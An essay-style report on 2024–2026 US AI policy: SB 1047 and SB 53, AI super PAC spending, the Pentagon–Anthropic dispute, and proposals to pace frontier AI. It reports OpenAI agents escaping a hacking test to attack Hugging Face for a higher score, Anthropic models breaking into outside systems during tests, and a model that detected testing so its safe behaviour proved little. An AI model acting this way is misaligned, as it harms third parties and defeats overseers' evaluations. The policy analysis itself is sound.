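Their best argument concerned open models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download for free and retrain. Under the bill, a company like Meta would have kept some responsibility for an altered copy unless someone had spent more than $10 million altering it. No company can foresee everything strangers will do with its model, or switch off the copies on their computers. Wiener limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, but developers still had to worry about liability. They might have stopped giving away their strongest models, and universities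 and small companies would have lost tools they could not afford to build.

Supporters could answer that a developer should hesitate before giving away a model that might help someone kill thousands of people. Whether the bill would have been a large burden depends on how often models pose that risk. The plans and audits alone would have been a small expense, since if they had cost $5 million, that would have been at most 5% of the training cost of any model the bill covered.

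The bill did not divide people neatly into accelerationists and decelerationists. Musk supported it while building his own AI company. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's support for an amended version as tentative. Legislators passed the bill overwhelmingly (Michigan Public, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

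In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California governor Gavin Newsom argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and he worried that it would curtail innovation. His concerns about small models and innovation are hard to reconcile, because covering small models would burden start-ups most. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported the bill, replied that restricting only how people use a dangerous model is hopeless, since nobody can enforce such limits on every user or on the model itself.

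Newsom was right that computation is a crude measure of danger, but it is a reasonable place to start if new and surprising abilities tend to appear first in the largest models.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
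| Safety plan | Developers write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Developers publish one and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | The state can sue over severe harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each breach of the rules |

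SB 53 dropped the duties that had most worried developers of open models. It doesn't limit how fast a company trains models or how capable they become, so "decelerationist" is a poor description of it. A company might still delay a release slightly because outsiders can now compare its conduct with its published plan.

### Vance in Paris and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By then the federal government had turned against much of this agenda. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the vice president told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. American technology companies had a commercial interest in the speech, because Vance was urging Europe to loosen rules they have to follow. He also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025).

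Vance also suggested that large companies want safety rules for their own benefit. All Global News' *JD Vance on AI* quotes him as saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for regulation, the government should ask whom the rules would help. This is a good question, but most of the large incumbents had opposed SB 1047.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would favor it, a strategy known as regulatory capture. The following month he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces that figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of these groups and who estimated that a few donors, chiefly Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy,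 had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

The total may well be right, but it covers research as well as persuasion. It includes grants to university laboratories that look for faults in AI models as well as publicity campaigns, so it doesn't measure how much anyone spent on changing public opinion. The donors also disagree about policy. Buterin, whom Weiss-Blatt includes, wants to speed up a long list of technologies.

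Sacks argued that the money had worked, citing polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Americans' worries do not fit his explanation well. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said that AI posed unprecedented risks but also had enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth, which a decelerationist in the broad sense would be unlikely to acknowledge.

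Weiss-Blatt's description of a top-down movement is better supported. A handful of donors paid for much of the field, and many of its organisations would be far smaller without them. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes a related complaint, that the movement attracted people with global poverty and then turned to AI. It dates the change to 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. The term "bait-and-switch" is unfair, because Open Philanthropy did this openly, global health continued to receive more of the movement's money than AI, and donors who wanted to buy bednets still can.

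### A $23 million fight over one seat in Manhattan

In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million and would follow Sacks's approach to regulation. Its leaders made the decelerationist charge without the slang when they told The Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow down the deployment of AI.

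The network wants one set of federal rules that would override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* says these laws include stronger state rules on consumer protection and liability. AI companies would save money if they no longer had to follow different laws in different states. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit parent, Public First Action, in February 2026. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to political organisations on the other side. Both networks support some guardrails and overlap on protecting children online, according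 to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

Their most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, makes large AI companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some effective altruists urged readers of the movement's forum to support him. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had given money to Leading the Future, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Rogelberg puts the total from groups that favour AI safety at $19 million.

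Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, trailing 35% to 39% with 85% of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher also supported AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, which goes further than anything in that law. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

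It is also unclear whether the money changed the result. Lasher was the favourite, and a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin was not a neutral observer, since Encode had sponsored SB 1047.

But perhaps the spending was aimed mainly at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they would have support. Before the vote, Newsday (2026) reported Bores's warning that the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers.

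The fight also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The network then spent mostly on safe seats, so it doesn't mean much that at least 41 of its 48 candidates won in November. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general-election race, about $5 million for a Republican senator in South Carolina, failed. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

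### Which side spent more

Effective altruists and their allies often reply to Sacks that the opponents of regulation have far more money. Those opponents spent more on the midterms by some counts but not by others.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million | Scripps News |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million | NDTV Profit |
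| Spending for or against candidates in federal filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million | Citation Needed |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8 million | $15 million | NDTV Profit |

Public First supplied the $63 million figure itself, and it probably includes work that doesn't appear in federal filings. If the figure is right, the side that wanted stricter rules outspent Leading the Future overall as well as in Manhattan. The filings and fundraising totals suggest that Leading the Future spent more overall.

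Opponents of regulation have a clearer lead in wider political giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mostly to help Republicans in both cases. The total of $166 million is about twice what Public First raised. Some of the money had little to do with AI, but a party may listen to a large donor on any subject.

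Public First's money is also harder to trace than its rival's main donations. Its super PACs for Democrats and Republicans had raised $29.2 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. About 80% of that came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated its own gift could not go towards elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigning.

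The donors whose names are public mostly work at AI companies. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows $1 million from Dario Amodei, nearly as much from another Anthropic employee, and $250,000 from a researcher at Google DeepMind. Amodei has past ties to the movement, but working at Anthropic doesn't make someone an effective altruist. A column in Townhall, a conservative site, accused effective altruists of hiding behind super PACs. The public filings neither prove this nor rule it out, because the non-profit's other backers are not publicly named.

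### The Pentagon and "defective altruism"

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the movement's name in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude, not over the speed of AI development. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). When the talks failed, Hegseth said he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

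*Department of War*, a post on the movement's forum, reproduces Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and called its terms of service "defective altruism". A person can object to mass surveillance without any view about extinction, future generations or expected value, so "effective altruism" had become an insult that officials could use against Anthropic on almost any subject. In his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), the Democratic senator Chris Coons called Anthropic's two limits commonsense policies that large majorities of Americans support. Anthropic said it supported all other lawful uses of AI for national security, and the Pentagon was already using Claude, so "decelerationist" would have been an odd description of either side.

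### Rules that voters never chose

A more serious complaint than Hegseth's would stand even if AI is as dangerous as effective altruists believe. A small circle of unelected donors, whom most voters have probably never heard of, pays for the research that describes the danger, for groups that write and promote bills, and for some of the people who advise officials on those bills. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz and Tallinn also put early money into Anthropic, which now campaigns for rules that it can easily follow.

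Such rules can hurt competitors even when they apply equally to everyone. If following them cost every company $10 million a year, Anthropic would lose about 0.015% of its $65 billion in annualised revenue, while a company with revenue of $500 million would lose 2%. A developer of open models might have to change its whole business. A company that already tests its models carefully also gains when the law makes careless rivals do the same. Citation Needed's *Networks* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of supporting policies for this reason.

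The bills partly answer the charge that such rules protect large companies from competition. SB 1047 exempted cheaper models, and SB 53 spares companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so the small start-ups that Garry Tan worries about would mostly be exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if it mainly protected large companies. Anthropic may still gain at the expense of its large rivals, but a company that sincerely believed in the danger would ask for the same rules, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule reduces the danger enough to justify the burden it imposes.

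The complaint about democracy is only partly right. Elected legislators passed SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an elected governor vetoed the first, and 99 senators voted to let states keep regulating AI. The public also seems to want more caution than it has been getting. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good. But few of them had thought hard about safety plans or incident reports. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey that ranked AI 29th in importance among 39 issues. A few determined donors can greatly influence the details of a subject that matters so little to most voters.

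The same is true of the other side. Saurav Ghosh, who works on campaign finance at the Campaign Legal Center, described Leading the Future's donors to Scripps News as "a really small group of people". Their network includes a non-profit, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation and, like Public First Action, can keep its donors' names secret.

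## July to December 2026: AI companies and researchers propose slowing the frontier

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no major AI company agreed. By the summer of 2026, founders and chief scientists of some of those companies were asking for a way to slow frontier AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic called for a mechanism for a coordinated worldwide pause on 4 June, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on pacing in July. Sam Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development.

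Their reasons mostly concerned what the companies' own models had begun to do, rather than the billion-year futures that longtermists consider.

### AI that speeds up AI research

By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, but coding is only part of research. If coding takes up half of a research project, having AI do it instantly would make the project twice as fast, not five times, and people would still have to decide which experiments to run.

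AI is getting better at choosing experiments too. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Fist and Khan also cite a simple forecast by METR, which tests AI models, in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

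The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which models help build better models, which then help even more. Fist and Khan say the evidence is still unclear on how much this speeds up progress, and that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns to research could keep progress at its present rate. But they think that if progress did accelerate, dangerous new abilities might appear every week instead of every few months, and defenders would have far less time to prepare.

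Noah Smith published their essay in the newsletter where he had told readers in 2023 not to be decels. He wrote in his introduction that he now sees a substantial chance that AI will design viruses that kill most people on Earth within a decade or two. He has not yet taken a side on pacing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. Trying to get a higher score, some of them escaped the closed test environment and attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that the attack lasted six days. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

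Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people. The agents did not decide to harm anyone, but they did harm while pursuing a high score, which is much closer to Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator. The incident does not show how much damage a stronger system would do. More than one company made this mistake. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

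An accelerationist could reply that this is how technology normally gets safer: something goes wrong, the company admits it, and engineers fix it. That fairly describes July 2026, but it would not describe a failure that did damage nobody could repair.

### A researcher resigns

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He suggested that avoiding a global race might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*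 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sceptics often suspect that such warnings are advertising, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon had less to gain from such advertising than most. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

His resignation is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves than the headlines suggest. He had worked there for only four months and told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what would come later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

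### A letter asking for the means to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees published on 28 July, asks the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that society may need the option to buy time, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

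That wording let people with quite different views sign. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but he signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee, addressing accelerationist followers, promised to fight any permanent pause.

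By one count soon after publication, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Mowshowitz notes that senior people were much more likely to sign. The count doesn't measure the views of staff who didn't sign, and signing this letter fell well short of endorsing a slowdown.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, thought the letter was far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed at once. The obvious reply, which follows from Bostrom's example of the heart patient, is that closing a bridge makes people late for work, whereas if AI is delayed, people it would have cured may die. But this justifies hurrying only if the delay would not make developing AI much safer.

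The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both want the option of going slower, but Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though all of them might prefer a world in which everyone slows down. A binding agreement would solve this, but agreements between competitors to hold back a product may break competition law, so the companies need the government's help to make one.

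### "AI 2040: Plan A" and four ways to pace American companies

Three weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group whose staff include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had proposed something much more ambitious. Its *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance slowly together and be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Kokotajlo admits that the people who would have to do this probably won't listen.

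Plan A involves a ten-year delay, but it is slow only compared with what its writers expect to happen otherwise. According to a footnote in the scenario, which one reader quotes, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI and robots. That is growth of about 70% a year, whereas Moll and Imas guess 4% to 5%.

In August the group turned to what the United States could do alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, which the staff worked out in less than a week and call tentative. The staff would start with the simplest option and then move to either the second or the third, which are harder to run but better if run well.

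| Option | Rule in the group's example | A weakness the group admits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers, and none trains better models | Companies could prepare training data in advance for use afterwards |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth less |
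| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | No company may run more than a 1% existential risk per month | Assessors may be wrong, or give in to pressure |

The second option addresses an old problem, that regulators can hardly tell safety research from research that makes models more powerful. If companies must publish the results and most of the code from their safety share, a company that uses it to build stronger models funds work that benefits its rivals. The drawback is that companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

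The third proposal has the most effect if AI research is accelerating quickly. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the latest one, so anyone following the rule gives up little. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up progress much should therefore not mind the rule.

The fourth is the group's favourite, because it allows fast progress whenever progress is safe. Its 1% is still a startling number. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together produce a risk of

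1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

This is close to the group's own example, in which the chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with the limit. The staff note that American aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They defend a far weaker standard for AI, arguing that a stricter one might let China take the lead.

For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5%, the average over the same 18 months is about 0.1% per company per month. If the assessors agreed with that estimate, the limit would add almost no burden beyond the assessments themselves, and people would argue mostly about who should do the assessing rather than about the rule.

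### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He opens with the case for speed. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet.

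He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of continuing access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Democratic coordination: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
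3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying how they might go wrong would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On effective altruism's forum in 2023, Belrose had made much the same complaint about a pause. In terms of Bostrom's model of waiting, Amodei is claiming that safety work now removes a larger share of the danger each year, which can change the best wait from none to several years.

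If, as Amodei argues, safety research is productive only on models capable of serious harm, companies have to build dangerous models before they can learn to make them safe. A company that wanted to keep going could also say in 2027 that the 2026 models had been too primitive to be worth stopping for. Amodei gives no test for when models are advanced enough to justify slowing down, only his own judgement that they now are.

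### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
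2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators may block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involved. For 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency says so, a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
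5. A qualified agency sets thresholds of capability. If a model would pass one without a matching improvement in safety, the agency can block its training or deployment. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds.

The fourth principle would slow AI development most when it was moving fastest. If AI could build a better successor in a week, a 90-day wait would stretch each generation from 7 days to as many as 97. If a generation takes six months, the same wait adds at most 50%, and probably less, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, which adds at most 8% to a six-month generation. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

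Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but complains that Amodei never explains that last belief, or says whether he would want a pause that included China. The difference between pacing and a pause is also smaller than Amodei makes it sound. Under his fifth principle, a regulator could block every stronger model for as long as safety research failed to keep up. If catching up took ten years, the frontier would be paused for ten years. Unlike the 2023 letter, his plan stops progress only when a company fails a test, and lets it resume when the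 company passes.

### What a regulator can promise

These proposals promise to keep the danger below some level and to avoid losing so much time that a rival takes the lead. In a November 2026 paper, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government can do both. In his model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI models stronger, and safety research, which builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model.

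Most of his numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example. At full speed, the transition from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The government allows a delay of up to 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up, so the transition can take up to 30 months. It also caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 0.016 each.

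Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, at which catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Safety research has to cut that by a factor of 57. If every chip worked on safety, knowledge would grow by at most 0.236 a month, on a scale where the hazard falls exponentially with knowledge. The shortest possible time is therefore

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

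This fits within 30 months. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it no longer fits, and no rule would let the government keep both promises. The government must then accept more danger or more delay.

Gan also describes a policy that does keep both, if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on safety, without making its models stronger, while its computing power quadruples. It can then follow its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as he assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

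Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because AI is much more useful, and computing power much more plentiful, towards the end. No company could survive 30 months without sales unless someone else paid its bills. If safety research is exactly as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version with 7.5 months of safety work at the start also leaves a risk of 8%. Under that version, customers lose 4.1% of the value of services over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two years.

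Gan acknowledges that all these numbers follow from judgements. Many people think 75% is much too high, but a much lower risk could still justify a delay. If the full-speed risk is 10%, close to Ord's estimate for the century, and the cap on the hazard falls in proportion, the policy with a full year of safety work would leave a risk of about 0.6%. The year's delay would then reduce the risk by more than nine percentage points. Even on generous assumptions about medicine, a reduction of 0.8 points would justify the delay for people alive today.

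The productivity of safety research matters far more, and nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that an ordinary month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, because that figure reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research achieves nothing, some kinds of slowdown are harmful because they only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this time-based risk. Gan's version of the minimum shares would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their research with older models, with a lag of 21 months instead of nine, would raise it by 16.8 points.

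The model also bears on Amodei's argument for having waited. Gan finds that a year's pause for safety work does the most good at the very beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting, for about nine months, is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. Gan's scenario starts with AI far beyond the models of 2023, so the result does not settle whether a pause would have been useful then. It suggests, though, that having better models to study is not enough to justify delaying safety work.

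### Who should set the pace

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Their approval required little of them. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and announced an AI company within four months. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) recounts. A slowdown would probably hurt chip sales at Jensen Huang's Nvidia, which responded to the July incidents with an alliance of companies working on AI safety and cybersecurity.

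In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proved little. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also points out that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones.

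Rodriguez, whose organisation belongs to the effective altruism movement, wants to slow only work on stronger models and leave today's products alone. The Future of Life Institute proposed the same in 2023.

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Banks have supervisors in their offices because governments put them there and can impose huge fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit next to engineers who earn far more, and might soon want a job like theirs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to expose the company's fraud. Early experience gives him some support. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the promise of employee-like access, reports that companies have not fully kept it, partly to protect trade secrets.

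Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already asked governments in the September essay to make evaluators compulsory. In the November essay he goes further, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, attacks the November essay from the opposite side to Karpf. He complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss how to make the regulators trustworthy, and that the big companies will end up writing the rules.

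The charge that Anthropic has a commercial motive is harder to dismiss. Karpf observes that the company is ahead in the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and would benefit from every step Amodei proposes. If all companies slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf also writes that Amodei has not been concerned enough to delay the share sale. The six-week training delay counts somewhat in Amodei's favour, because Anthropic took it alone and he says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic also needed better security for its own sake, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice.

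A general slowdown would harm investors and others. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. Companies and officials also fear that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project answers that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would weaken as China caught up.

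Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. That protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but an unreleased model can still do harm itself, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. Fist and Khan write that AI companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before anyone else can. If progress accelerates, the same delay could leave a few companies with AI far stronger than everyone else's, which bayeslord had feared from the start.

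## September to December 2026: the campaign against effective altruism, and whether the label fits

Officials in the Trump administration responded to Amodei's September essay calling for slower frontier AI development by attacking effective altruism. On 14 September, within days of the essay, Trump told Jensen Huang that the robots "will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). A Defense Department account on X posted a picture of Trump saluting, overlaid with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, thinks this interview was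 the first time anyone publicly blamed the movement for Amodei's proposal, as he writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*.

Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes several of Trump's posts, including one saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had warned about climate change, another supposed hoax. An effort to draft a global agreement on restricting AI began to gather support before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) reports that Trump ended the effort by rejecting any "globalist scheme of control".

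### A memo about shrimp and families

The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. According to the memo, effective altruists "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and people who may never exist over the living. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism and legal protection for digital minds, but does not tie any of these to Dario Amodei.

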